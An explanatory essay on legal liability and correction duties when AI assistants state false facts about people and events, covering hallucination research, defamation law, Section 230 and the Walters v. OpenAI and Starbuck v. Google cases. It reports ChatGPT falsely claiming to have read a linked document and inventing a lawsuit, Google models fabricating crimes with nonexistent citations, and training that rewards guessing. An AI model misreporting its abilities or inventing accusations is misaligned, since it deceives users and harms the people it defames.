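# Liability and correction duties for AI systems that misstate current events

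## How assistants get events wrong, and the legal ideas that apply

An AI assistant is a chatbot or search feature that answers questions in its own sentences. Examples include OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries shown above its search results. People ask assistants about the news, firms they might hire and each other, and some of the answers are false. Since 2023, people and companies who found false statements about themselves in these answers have sued the developers (the companies that make and run the assistants) or complained to regulators. Courts and agencies in the United States, Europe and China have had to settle these disputes with law that developed mostly for newspapers, bookshops and websites.

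Engineers use "hallucination" to mean a false statement that a system generates without support from its sources. Many false answers are instead based on the wrong source or an old one.

### Four routes to a false answer

In an invented case, Nora Tideswell is treasurer of Brackwater Ferries. In March, money goes missing and police question her. In May, they clear her and charge a contractor she had reported. A different woman, Norah Tideswell, is a dentist in another county with a 2019 conviction for insurance fraud. In June, somebody asks an assistant what happened with Tideswell and the ferry company.

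The assistant may answer from training alone, without looking anything up. The user then reads, say, that Tideswell resigned in 2022 over forged invoices, which nobody ever reported. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the best-known account of why this happens; three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. They asked an open model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. Their argument starts from an easier task, in which a model only has to sort an even mix of statements into valid and false. They prove that a model's error rate in writing statements has a floor, set by its error rate in sorting them:

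$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are, and is usually small after the first stage of training. A birthday has 364 wrong dates for one right one, so |V|/|E| is close to zero. If nothing in the training data separates the right date from the others, the sorting error approaches one half and the floor approaches one. As a rule of thumb, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Roughly the same applies to a ferry treasurer mentioned once in a local paper.

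Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often fails to because most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing raises the score. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that this analysis does not empirically separate the effect of the model not knowing a fact from the effect of rewarding guesses. The distinction has some legal relevance because a developer can change what it rewards, and courts judge negligence by what a developer could reasonably have done.

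Most assistants can also answer a question from web pages fetched when it is asked, a method engineers call retrieval. This helps a great deal with recent events, but only if the assistant searches for the right thing. An answer that police "are investigating" Tideswell was true in March but is false in June. *BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) tested for this kind of outdated answer with pairs of questions about one event. For example, the computer scientist Tony Hoare died in March 2026. One question asked whether he was alive, and its partner asked for veteran British computer scientists who might write a foreword. At high reasoning effort, the systems nearly always found a death when asked directly. On the indirect requests, with each model's own search tool, accuracy fell by a median of 27.5 points, and the systems routinely recommended dead people, usually without checking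 whether they were alive. So an assistant will probably answer correctly if a user asks whether police cleared Tideswell, but may not if the user asks for background on local scandals.

An assistant can also misread the page it finds or rely on a poor source. It might find the May article, which reports that prosecutors charged a contractor whom Tideswell had reported, and answer that "prosecutors charged Tideswell". Or it might find only an anonymous forum post and repeat that. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, put questions from same-day BBC reporting to six chatbots and sorted the 1,497 errors by cause. In 38.8% of the errors, the search had found nothing relevant enough. In another 32.7%, it had found a page on the same topic with different details, which the answer accurately repeated. Misreading the right page accounted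 for only 3.3%, and losing a qualifier (writing "enacted" for "proposed") for 1.5%. These shares are rough, since three language models did the sorting and all three gave the same classification for barely half the errors. Rare errors can still be serious, as when an assistant loses a qualifier and turns "questioned" into "charged".

Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, reached nearly the opposite diagnosis. They found that leading models often went wrong even when they had all the necessary evidence, because old and new versions of a fact were both online and the conflicting pages misled them. The two studies probably disagree largely because they used different questions. Each BBC question turned on one detail in one article, whereas Hu and colleagues used questions that take several steps, some of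 which the question-writers had revised until leading models failed. A developer facing a complaint would need a better search index under the first diagnosis and better handling of contradictory pages under the second.

Users also introduce errors through their questions. When Suzgun and colleagues altered one fact in a question about a real event, the weakest of four models accepted the false premise 64% of the time. A user who wrongly assumes that Tideswell went to prison and asks why may well get a made-up reason.

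The last route is merging two people who share a name. The answer describes the ferry treasurer correctly but adds the dentist's fraud conviction. *AmbigDocs* (2024) calls output a "merged answer" when it mixes facts about different entities that share a name without telling them apart. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) collected 500 ambiguous names from Wikipedia, each shared by 4.6 entries on average, and showed that language models could combine true claims about namesakes into false biographies.

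In July 2023 Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, sued Microsoft for $25 million because its Bing search engine had confused him with Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist. *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026), a memorandum by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, shows how Bing's summary joined the two men's biographies with the word "however". The court sent the dispute to arbitration in October 2024, so it may never produce a public ruling on merged identities.

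### A person, a company, an event

All four Tideswell errors concern an identifiable person, as defamation claims ordinarily do. Defamation is a false statement of fact, communicated to a third party, that harms a person's reputation. According to the Digital Media Law Project, the answer need not name her if people who know her would recognise her. But a statement can be false, personal and upsetting without being defamatory. New Jersey's highest court held in 1989 that a mistaken report of a living person's death gave that person no claim. European data protection law reaches further here, because its accuracy principle covers personal data whether or not the error harms anyone's reputation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that a taskforce of European regulators took the view in May 2024 that the principle applies to what ChatGPT generates about people.

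Companies can also sue for defamation and for a related claim, injurious falsehood, which the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Second, Torts* (1977) describes as liability for financial loss that a false statement causes. If an assistant wrongly tells customers that police have shut Brackwater Ferries, the company can count the cancelled bookings. Individuals often don't have such clear evidence of harm to show a court.

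A false statement about an event may leave no one able to sue. American defamation law requires the statement to be "of and concerning" the plaintiff, and an answer that gives the wrong polling day could mislead a whole town without being about anyone in particular. Private lawsuits offer no remedy for errors of this kind, which include some of the most consequential errors about current events, so any duty to correct them has to come from a regulator, a statute or the developer's own policy.

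### What a plaintiff must prove

The American Law Institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars whose Restatements summarise the law that state courts have made. Section 558 of the second Restatement, which Yale Law Tech (2021) reprints, lists four elements:

- a false and defamatory statement about someone else
- publication to a third party, without a privilege that excuses it
- fault amounting at least to negligence
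- harm, or a kind of statement for which the law does not require proof of special harm

The American Law Institute's members approved a first draft of the new defamation chapter in 2026. The ALI Adviser's *Why Unify Libel and Slander* explains that the draft merges written and spoken defamation into one wrong and requires fault for both.

A defamatory statement is published once one person other than the plaintiff reads it, so a single private chat can count. It is harder to decide whether a developer has the knowledge that publication requires. Robert Post, one of the two scholars drafting the new chapter, explains in The ALI Adviser's *Project Spotlight* that a person publishes a defamatory statement only if they actually know the content of what they transmit. Nobody at a developer reads an answer before the user does, so Post's condition, taken literally, might mean that a developer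 publishes nothing until somebody complains. But Post was discussing libraries and other distributors of people's words, whereas an assistant composes its own. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that defamation law has only ever required defendants to publish the words, or go on publishing them, with the required state of mind, whether or not they wrote them. On that view, a developer is liable when a defective design produced the statement.

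### Fault, and what notice does to it

Strict liability, the lowest standard, requires no fault. FindLaw describes it as the common-law rule for defamation, under which a publisher could owe money for an honest mistake.

Negligence, the next level of fault, is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person or company would take. Under US Supreme Court decisions that built on *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a private person must prove at least negligence when the statement touches a matter of public concern. Tideswell would probably count as a private person. Her lawyers would ask whether a careful developer would have made the assistant check the story's date, or decline to answer when it had found nothing reliable.

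Politicians and other public figures who sue must prove the highest level of fault, "actual malice", by clear and convincing evidence. This means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The term does not refer to ill will. If the defendant is an organisation, the plaintiff must also trace that state of mind to the people responsible for the publication, a rule the Delaware Superior Court repeated in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). At a newspaper, that means a reporter or an editor, but it is not obvious who those people are for an AI assistant, because no employee chose the sentence.

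A complaint may supply the missing knowledge that a statement is false. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, gives the example of Donna, who posts something false about Paul in good faith, then leaves it up after Paul sends her convincing proof of the error. Quinn Emanuel notes that courts traditionally measure fault at the moment of publication, which helps Donna if she is sued over later readings. That rule may help a developer less, because an assistant generates a new answer for each user, and every answer after the complaint is arguably a new publication. But the wording varies between answers, so a developer can dispute whether a complaint about a false story of forged invoices gave it notice of a later one about a stolen cash box.

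### Why the law shields those who carry other people's words

A bookshop cannot check every book it sells. The older common law therefore did not hold distributors liable until someone told them that a particular item was defamatory, after which they had to withdraw it or be ready to defend a lawsuit. In the early 1990s American courts began to apply these ideas to online services. According to the free-speech organisation FIRE, even CompuServe, an early service that did not moderate its users' posts, could face liability once somebody complained. A service with huge numbers of posts would have to investigate each complaint quickly or delete the post to be safe. Deleting takes less work, so anyone who disliked a true statement could get it removed by objecting.

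Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230, the U.S. Code's *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information supplied by "another information content provider". European law gives services only conditional protection. Lavi contrasts the broad American immunity with the European "notice-and-takedown" model, now set out in Articles 4 to 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act.

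Both shields, which lawyers call intermediary immunity, depend on the words having come from someone else. Section 230 defines an information content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. If an assistant copies a sentence from a newspaper's page, the newspaper supplied it. No one else wrote the invented resignation over forged invoices, so the case for immunity looks weak there. Summaries fall in between, because the facts may come from a website while the model writes the sentence that distorts them.

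### Payment, stopping, correcting, telling

Damages are money for harm already done. A court can award them for provable loss, such as a cancelled contract, and sometimes presumes harm without proof. But according to Quinn Emanuel, even a private plaintiff may need to show actual malice to get presumed damages on matters of public concern.

An injunction orders the defendant to stop doing something or not to repeat it, with penalties for disobedience. American courts long refused to issue injunctions against libel, even after a plaintiff had won. Ardia's *Freedom of speech, defamation, and injunctions* describes how a growing number began to grant them in the late twentieth century. *Anti-Libel Injunctions* explains that appellate courts generally condemn an order issued before trial, when a judge has found only that the plaintiff will probably win. An order issued after a full trial is more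 likely to be upheld. Such orders were often pointless against newspapers, which seldom reprint a story after losing a lawsuit over it. An assistant may generate the same falsehood for the next person who asks, which makes an injunction more useful but also harder to word.

Blocking a false statement does not correct it. A developer could block every answer that contains Tideswell's name, but then users would see neither the accusation nor the fact that police cleared her. Correction means that the next user who asks gets the true account. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says that legal remedies of this kind assume a record that someone can correct, and a language model has no file on Tideswell to edit.

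The people who read the June answer still believe it. A newspaper can print a correction for roughly the same audience that saw the mistake, but an assistant gives each answer privately, so Tideswell has no way to find the people who read this one. Only the developer might be able to tell them, and only if it has kept a record of which users received the claim.

The same four questions apply to each dispute that follows. Is the speaker the developer, the website the answer came from, or the user whose question steered it? How much fault must the injured party prove? What changes once the developer has notice? Does the injured party get money, a block on the false answer, a corrected answer, or a notice to the people who read the false one?

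## Walters v. OpenAI: a false answer, a warning label and no liability

On 19 May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court of Gwinnett County, Georgia, ruled for OpenAI in a defamation suit brought by the radio host Mark Walters. Walters had sued because ChatGPT generated a false story that he had embezzled money. The only user who read the story was a journalist, who checked it and never published it. Cason gave three grounds for her ruling, each enough to decide the case. The facts strongly favored OpenAI, so it takes some care to work out what the ruling means for other cases.

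### The chat of 3 May 2023

Walters hosts two nationally syndicated radio programmes about gun rights. The journalist, Frederick Riehl, edits the gun-rights website AmmoLand.com and had been friends with Walters for more than a decade. Riehl also sat on the board of the Second Amendment Foundation (SAF), an advocacy group for which Walters sometimes acted as a spokesman. On 3 May 2023 SAF sued Washington State's attorney general, Robert Ferguson, over his office's investigations of the group. Riehl had the press release and a copy of the complaint.

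OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) describes Riehl's next prompts in order. He pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT, which summarised them correctly. He then opened a new chat and supplied only a link. The version he was using had no internet access, and it answered that it could not read documents online. When Riehl pasted the link again, ChatGPT produced a summary anyway, about an unnamed SAF treasurer who had embezzled funds. He asked once more whether it could read the link. It answered yes and named the defendant as Mark Walters, who had never been SAF's treasurer. It eventually generated the full text of a complaint in a nonexistent lawsuit, *Gottlieb v. Walters*, in which SAF's founder, Alan Gottlieb, accused Walters of fraud.

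Riehl searched for the accusations online and found nothing, and the case number belonged to an unrelated lawsuit. He then phoned Gottlieb, who told him the whole thing was made up. According to the ABA Journal, it took him about an hour and a half to establish that the claims were false. The next day he and Walters each entered the same prompts word for word and could not reproduce the error.

Walters sued a month later, without first telling OpenAI about the mistake. Cason let the case proceed in January 2024. The order gave no detailed reasons, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Lets First AI Libel Case Go Forward* points out. After both sides gathered evidence, OpenAI asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. A judge may grant it only if the parties have no genuine dispute about any fact that matters.

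### Whether anyone could have taken it as fact

In Georgia, a statement is defamatory only if a reasonable reader could understand it as describing actual facts about the plaintiff. This test often protects satire and fiction.

Cason held that the ChatGPT answer also failed the test, because a reader in Riehl's position could not have taken it as fact. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes Cason's reasoning at length. The lawsuit was newer than the model's training data, and OpenAI had repeatedly warned Riehl about errors, both in its terms of use and in a line under the text box that read "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". Riehl had also seen the system give "flat-out fictional" answers before.

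Walters replied that a label does not determine how readers understand a text. *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (Walters, 2025) relied on *Smith v. Stewart* (2008). In that case, a Georgia appeals court held that calling a book a novel gives no protection if readers could reasonably take a passage as describing real events. Walters argued that OpenAI offered ChatGPT as a research tool and that people don't expect fiction from one.

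A clinic at New York University's law school filed a brief that supported neither side but was critical of OpenAI on this point. Musser, Wang and Karr (2024), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Technology Law and Policy Clinic*, accepted that disclaimers count but wanted the court to weigh them against everything else the user saw. They cited an earlier Georgia case in which a speaker who said he was not accusing the plaintiffs of an "atrocious act" had still, in context, accused them. They also borrowed an example from the law professor Eugene Volokh: a newspaper that calls a named man a child molester cannot protect itself with a front-page notice that it sometimes gets things wrong. ChatGPT's answers had also undercut the warnings. It first said it could not read the link, then said it had read the document, and later described the invented complaint as genuine.

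The clinic's position seems right about the general disclaimer, because a warning that some answers are wrong does not tell the reader which ones. Cason wrote that a reasonable user like Riehl would not have believed the accusation "without attempting to verify it", but someone who tries to verify an accusation has already understood it as a factual claim, which a reader of parody does not do. If the disclaimer under the text box were enough by itself, then, as Goldman observes, lawsuits of this kind would be pointless.

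Riehl's personal knowledge is a much better reason for the result, although the evidence about it was more mixed than the ruling suggests. OpenAI quoted his testimony that he knew at once that the answer misdescribed SAF's complaint. Walters quoted other parts of the same deposition, where Riehl called the output "very convincing" and said "I'm clearly suspecting Mark Walters at this point". The two accounts are compatible, because Riehl apparently knew that ChatGPT had the wrong document but wondered for a while whether it had found a different, real lawsuit in files that were not public. OpenAI acknowledged this testimony in a footnote and answered that no reasonable user would have drawn that conclusion. Cason found that Riehl did not believe the output, but a jury arguably should have decided that, because the judge had to read the evidence in Walters's favour on this motion.

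The warnings may also carry less weight over time. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, expects the "no reasonable reader" finding to become harder to sustain as people rely on assistants more and check them less. In a 2023 passage that Musser and colleagues quote, OpenAI similarly observed that invented answers can become more dangerous as models become more truthful, because users learn to trust them. The point about old training data is already out of date for assistants that search the web, which can answer questions about a lawsuit filed the same day. The Delaware court in *Starbuck v. Google* had to decide how far *Walters* applied to a plaintiff who had complained first, and a German court has ruled on disclaimers in the Munich publishers' case.

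### Negligence, measured by the industry

Georgia courts judge a publisher's negligence by the skill and experience that members of its profession normally exercise. Under *Gettner v. Fitzgerald* (2009), which OpenAI cited, the profession sets much of that standard, and a plaintiff would normally prove it with expert testimony.

OpenAI's expert, Christopher Jules White, reported that the company had gone to "great lengths" to reduce invented answers by training its models on enormous amounts of data and then adjusting them with human feedback. He added that all the major language models could make this sort of mistake, and that no developer could check each answer for accuracy before the user saw it. Walters had no expert, and nobody contradicted White. Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* (2025) quotes Cason's finding that OpenAI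 had exercised reasonable care, which she based on its "industry-leading" work to reduce errors and its "robust and recurrent warnings".

Walters's main argument was that OpenAI had been negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it would invent things. Cason answered that this would be "a standard of strict liability, not negligence", because developers would have to pay for every mistake, however much care they took. This is a good answer to the argument Walters made. Newspaper editors know that their papers will print something false in the coming year, and courts do not treat that knowledge as negligence. Musser and colleagues, who had little sympathy for OpenAI's disclaimers, similarly wrote that if nobody can eliminate hallucination, a rule like Walters's would make it negligent to deploy any model.

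A developer can do as well as its competitors and still be negligent. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a famous American negligence case, tugboats lost their barges in a storm. Most tugs at the time did not carry reliable radio receivers, which would have picked up the weather warnings, but the court held the owners liable anyway because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. Courts defer more to custom when they judge professionals, and *Gettner* offers some support for treating publishers the same way. But newspapers developed their customs over generations of reporting and lawsuits, whereas ChatGPT was about five months old when Riehl used it. Goldman adds that OpenAI is so large that it more or less sets its own standard and will probably always meet it. A smaller developer might fail to meet that standard.

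Musser and colleagues proposed a different test, taken from the law on defective products. The plaintiff would have to identify a reasonable alternative design that was technically feasible and marketable at the time and would have made the harm less likely. Competitors' practices would still be evidence of what is feasible. The court would also ask whether the developer had supervised the system properly after release, for instance by filtering out a false claim it could have blocked.

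Riehl's chat suggests one possible alternative. ChatGPT correctly refused to summarize the link at first, and produced the invented summary only when he pasted the link again. An expert for Walters could have examined whether OpenAI had a way to make ChatGPT keep refusing, perhaps with a fixed rule for links it could not open, and how that rule would have affected ordinary users. This may well have been impractical in 2023, and the clinic thought it unclear whether OpenAI could have prevented the output. But the court heard no evidence either way. Cason's negligence finding therefore rests largely on Walters's lack of proof, and a plaintiff with a competent expert could get a different result under the same legal standard.

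AEI (2025), a Washington think tank, defended the ruling on policy grounds. It argued that the ruling gives developers a reason both to warn users and to keep reducing errors, and that a person can still sue a newspaper that prints a chatbot's falsehood. The argument about incentives holds as long as courts require both warnings and work to reduce errors. A warning costs almost nothing, and if it were enough, expensive research to reduce errors would earn a developer no extra legal protection. There is also no newspaper to sue when a reader believes the chatbot's answer and acts on it.

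### Actual malice and the "neighborhood gossip"

Cason also held that Walters, given his radio audience, was a public figure at least for the controversy at issue, and so had to prove actual malice. Walters had objected that there was no controversy, because nobody had been debating embezzlement at SAF until ChatGPT generated the false allegation, and that under Georgia precedent a defendant cannot turn someone into a public figure by inventing the dispute. OpenAI defined the controversy much more broadly, as the work of gun-rights organisations and corruption within them. Walters seems to have the stronger argument, because OpenAI's definition would require anyone prominent in a field to prove actual malice over almost any invented scandal in that field.

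To show actual malice, Walters argued that OpenAI's own warnings proved it knew it was spreading falsehoods. The company kept telling users that ChatGPT might be wrong, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers "the least of anybody on Earth". Walters compared OpenAI to a neighborhood gossip who begins, "I don't know if this is true or not, but…", and then passes the story on.

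The comparison works better against OpenAI's first defence than on actual malice. Neighbours still hear an accusation after a gossip's preamble, which is a fair reply to the claim that warnings remove an answer's factual meaning. But actual malice requires awareness that the particular statement is probably false. A gossip knows what she is repeating and whom it concerns, while no one at OpenAI knew that this statement existed. Cason found that the company's warnings and efforts to avoid errors weighed against recklessness.

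OpenAI wanted a broader rule, under which a plaintiff must identify individuals at the company who had the guilty knowledge. It suggested in a footnote that a computer's output could hardly ever meet the actual malice standard. Walters called this a licence to release a machine that lies about people, on the ground that no person is involved. Musser and colleagues thought OpenAI had misread *New York Times v. Sullivan*, in which the Supreme Court looked at the people responsible for the publication. At a developer, those could be the employees who design or monitor the system. Musser and colleagues would allow a finding of actual malice where a developer receives credible notice that its assistant keeps repeating a specific falsehood, can filter it out, and does nothing. Walters could not use that theory because he had given no notice and the error was not repeated.

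### Damages and the missing retraction request

At his deposition, Walters agreed that he was not claiming to have been harmed. He had even told friends about the "massive" publicity the lawsuit brought him. He therefore could not recover compensation for actual loss.

Walters still asked for presumed damages, which require no proof of harm but do require proof of actual malice when the statement involves a matter of public concern. He argued that a private, wholly invented story was not a matter of public concern. He cited *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), in which the US Supreme Court allowed presumed damages without proof of actual malice over a false credit report sent to five subscribers, whereas ChatGPT's story had gone to one person. Cason rejected the argument, and thought it was irrelevant because Walters had conceded that he suffered no damage. It might work better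 for a private person, since most assistant answers have a single reader and many don't concern anything the public is debating.

Walters was also barred from punitive damages because he never requested a correction or retraction before suing, which Georgia law requires of libel plaintiffs who seek such damages. The omission barred only punitive damages, so it would not by itself have defeated a plaintiff with a provable loss. Walters called the request a useless formality because Riehl already knew the truth, OpenAI denied having made any statement, and it was unclear what retracting a chat would involve, since the company could hardly withdraw in a later session what ChatGPT had generated in an earlier one.

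He had a point that the statute fits a newspaper, which can print a notice. But a message to OpenAI would have let the company block the claim. If ChatGPT had then repeated it, Walters would have had evidence that OpenAI knew the claim was false, which his case lacked. He complained that OpenAI would not say whether it had done anything to prevent a repetition, and the judgment did not require it to do so. The only reader of the false story had learned the truth from Gottlieb by telephone.

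### A different reader, a different court

If a prospective employer, rather than Riehl, had asked about Walters, the employer would have seen the same warning under the text box, but would not have had the real complaint or known who SAF's treasurer was. The first ground would then be at its weakest, because it would rest on the general disclaimer alone. Walters would also have a loss to claim if the employer turned him down because of the answer and he found out why. He said that he had no way of knowing whether he had lost business because of the story. But the findings on fault hardly depend on Riehl, because they rest on what OpenAI had done and on how little evidence Walters brought.

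No other court has to follow the ruling, because a Georgia superior court is a trial court, although other judges may find its reasoning persuasive. The actual malice rule comes from the US Supreme Court and applies across the country. The retraction requirement and the professional standard in *Gettner* are Georgia law, and other states' rules may differ. Tedone thinks a similar claim would also struggle in England, because the Defamation Act 2013 requires serious harm to reputation, which is difficult to show when the only reader did not believe the statement.

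The case also did little to settle who counts as the speaker of ChatGPT's output. OpenAI did not invoke Section 230 in its summary judgment brief. It argued in a footnote that mistaken software output is not a publication under Georgia law, and in a 2023 motion it had described ChatGPT as a tool that assists users. Bar and Bench reports that the court found no publication because Riehl never spread the story, but Goldman and Tedone both list only the other three grounds for the ruling. In defamation law, communicating a statement to one reader is ordinarily enough to publish it.

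## Starbuck v. Google: a public figure who complained first

Walters sued over a single answer and had never told OpenAI about the mistake. The law firm Haynes Boone lists notice to the developer among the facts that could change the result in a later case. Robby Starbuck, an activist known for campaigning against corporate diversity programmes, says he complained to Google about false answers for twenty months before its assistants generated the statements he sued over. On 24 July 2026, a Delaware judge, Meghan Adams, let his lawsuit go ahead.

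In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Adams (2026) denied Google's entire motion to dismiss. When ruling on such a motion, before either side has gathered evidence, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether he could win if they were. Nobody has yet proved what Google knew or did, and Adams wrote that she was not endorsing Starbuck's account. Google assumed, for this motion only, that an AI output can be defamatory, so she did not decide that question. The suit was still pending in September, when Calvert (2026) discussed it in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*.

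### The earlier suit against Meta

Starbuck had already sued Meta in April 2025, for $5 million, according to HotAir's *Robby Starbuck Sues Meta Over False Claims Its AI Made About Him* (2025). Fortune reports that he learned of the problem in August 2024, during a campaign against Harley-Davidson. A motorcycle dealership that disliked the campaign posted a screenshot in which Meta's assistant falsely placed him at the 6 January 2021 riot at the US Capitol. Meta tried to fix the error after he complained. But The Daily Signal reports that in April 2025 Starbuck found the assistant's voice feature was telling users that he had pleaded guilty to disorderly conduct over the riot and that the authorities should consider taking away his parental rights.

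Starbuck and Meta settled in August 2025. *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit* (Brittain, 2025) reports that Starbuck afterwards advised Meta on AI bias. The exact terms remain undisclosed (PPC Land, *Activist sues Google over AI generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*, 2025), so the public does not know whether Meta paid him or how it changed the assistant. The settlement has little bearing on the Google case because the two suits appear to involve different models and largely different false claims (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI*, 2025).

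### Twenty months of complaints

In December 2023 Starbuck found that Bard, Google's first chatbot, was describing him as an admirer of the white supremacist Richard Spencer and citing articles that did not exist. *Complaint* (Starbuck, 2025) alleges that Bard also produced arguments for executing him. On 13 December he posted about this on X, tagging Google, its chief executive Sundar Pichai and its chief scientist Jeff Dean, and asked for a correction. Carla Sonnenberg, a Google employee who had tested Bard, contacted him that day, and he emailed her the details. He posted again on 22 February 2024 and tagged Jack Krawczyk, a senior director, who then followed his account. Two days later Sonnenberg wrote that she had tried to help and had just resigned.

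Starbuck gives few details about the next seventeen months. His lawyers wrote to Google on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and its legal support team confirmed receiving the letters. The 22 outputs he is suing over date from 14 August to 17 October 2025, after both letters. He attributes the first fifteen to Gemma, a Google model that outside developers can download, and most of the rest to Gemini, which had replaced Bard. Nine of the 22 concern sexual misconduct, including the rape of a minor. Four place him at or near the Capitol riot, although he says he was in Tennessee that day. The last describes him shooting a man in the leg over a parking space. Google does not contend that any of these statements are true.

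When Starbuck sued, Google spokesman José Castañeda said the claims mostly concerned "hallucinations in Bard that we addressed in 2023". But none of the 22 outputs came from Bard. Claims Journal made the same mistake when it reported the ruling. Castañeda also said that Google had tried to work with Starbuck's lawyers, whereas Starbuck alleges that the company "sat back and did nothing".

### The Delaware standard

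A complaint survives in Delaware if it is "reasonably conceivable" that the plaintiff could recover, which Adams treated as a question of what is possible. Federal courts require more: the claim must be plausible. Google argued that Delaware sets a higher bar for defamation suits, to protect speech. Adams traced the cases Google cited back to federal decisions and found no Delaware authority that clearly raised the bar. She also rejected Google's view that Starbuck had to "plead" actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, because that burden applies to proof, after discovery (when each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath).

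*Can AI Libel You* (Volokh and Bambauer, 2026) describes Delaware's pleading rules as unusually permissive. A federal judge might have dismissed the same complaint, or at least judged some parts of it much more strictly.

Google argued that Starbuck had not adequately alleged publication, actual malice or damages. It did not rest any of these arguments on Section 230.

### Whether anyone else read the outputs

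Google challenged the publication element, objecting that Starbuck had not identified who received the 22 outputs. He had described two encounters in 2025. A woman asked him, "is it true you had all those women accuse you?", after a member of her mothers' group pulled up a biography of him written by Google's AI. A stranger believed that he had taken part in the Capitol riot, also because of something read on Google AI. He also said that his children and colleagues had received false statements. Adams held that Starbuck did not have to name the two people yet, though Starbuck's lawyer accepted at the hearing that they would eventually have to testify.

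These encounters do not clearly involve any of the 22 outputs. Starbuck does not say when in 2025 they happened, so the two people may have read older answers, generated before the letters. As evidence that people had read the 22 outputs, Adams relied on a Gemini-generated claim that 2,843,917 users had received false information about Starbuck, and she called this figure "the necessary link". She reasoned that somebody must have received each of the 22 outputs, and that if millions of people had read falsehoods about him, a court could infer that some had read these.

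Starbuck may also have been the only reader of some outputs, which would then not count as published. Google told the court that he had deliberately misused its tools to produce the false statements. It argued in its motion that if he "himself elicited at least some" of them, this would "foreclose any claim for defamation", according to Mind Matters (2025), which is scathing about the argument. Google is probably right about answers that nobody else saw. But Starbuck says that the outputs of 15 August came in reply to somebody else's questions, and the argument does not cover the mothers' group. Google may have logs of who asked what, which is a good reason to let the case reach discovery.

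Google also relied on *Walters*, where the journalist who read the false story did not believe it. Adams responded that Delaware does not require proof that the reader believed a defamatory statement, only that a third party would understand it as defamatory. The Georgia judge in *Walters* had also considered whether a reasonable reader could take the AI's answer as fact. She decided that question after discovery, when she knew what the journalist had seen and already knew, but Adams had no such record.

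Google's disclaimers failed at this stage for a similar reason. Google asked Adams to take judicial notice of them, which means accepting a fact without evidence because nobody could reasonably dispute it. She refused because, even if the wording was undisputed, she could not tell which warning appeared to which user or how prominent it was. Google can raise the disclaimers again once it has that evidence, but they may still help it less than OpenAI's did in *Walters*. The woman from the mothers' group lacked the kind of inside knowledge the journalist in that case had, and she took the accusation seriously enough to ask Starbuck about it.

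### Damages without a lost contract

Delaware presumes harm from some kinds of defamatory statement, including false accusations of serious crime. Google argued that the law of Tennessee, where Starbuck lives, should apply instead, because Tennessee does not presume damages. Adams did not have to choose between them, because the harm Starbuck alleged was enough under either state's law. In *West v. Media General* (2001), Tennessee's highest court accepted humiliation or emotional distress as sufficient harm, even without financial loss. Starbuck had described his fear that somebody who believed the accusations would attack him or his family, citing earlier death threats and the assassination of Charlie Kirk, another conservative commentator, in September 2025.

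This was enough for the claim to proceed. But Starbuck also says he would face serious threats because of his activism even without Google's answers, so a jury would have to decide how much of his fear came from the answers. He is seeking an estimated $15 million or more in compensation, plus punitive damages.

### What Google knew after the letters

Both sides accepted for this motion that Starbuck is a public figure, so he must prove actual malice. Developers can argue, as Crowell & Moring's *Can AI Defame* sets out, that hallucinations do not result from human choice and so cannot show knowledge or recklessness. This argument is persuasive for a first error, but much less so once the people in charge know that the assistant keeps falsely accusing the same man of crimes.

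According to Adams, Starbuck might prove actual malice by showing that his lawyers' letters identified the same 22 claims and reached the people responsible for policing the assistants' outputs, who could have stopped the claims but did nothing. This is speculation so far, because neither side filed the letters and Adams did not know what was in them. Both letters also came before the first of the 22 outputs, so they could have identified those claims only if the assistants had generated them earlier. That is quite possible for the sexual assault allegations but seems less likely for the shooting, which Starbuck dates to an answer of 17 October.

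The strength of this theory depends on how specific the notice has to be. In *Walters*, it was not enough that OpenAI knew ChatGPT sometimes invented things. If the law required notice of the exact false story, Starbuck's complaints would be almost useless, because the outputs keep naming new accusers, who he says do not exist, with new dates and places. A sensible middle position would be that a developer that knows its assistant repeatedly invents sexual assault allegations against Starbuck has good reason to think the next one is false too. A letter about those allegations might then cover most of the nine outputs on sexual misconduct, but not the shooting.

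People often deny true accusations, and American courts have long held that a denial alone need not make a publisher doubt its story. But Google could have checked many of the claims about Starbuck quickly. He alleges that the cited articles did not exist and that their links were dead or led to unrelated pages. If his letters pointed this out, Google had much more than a denial.

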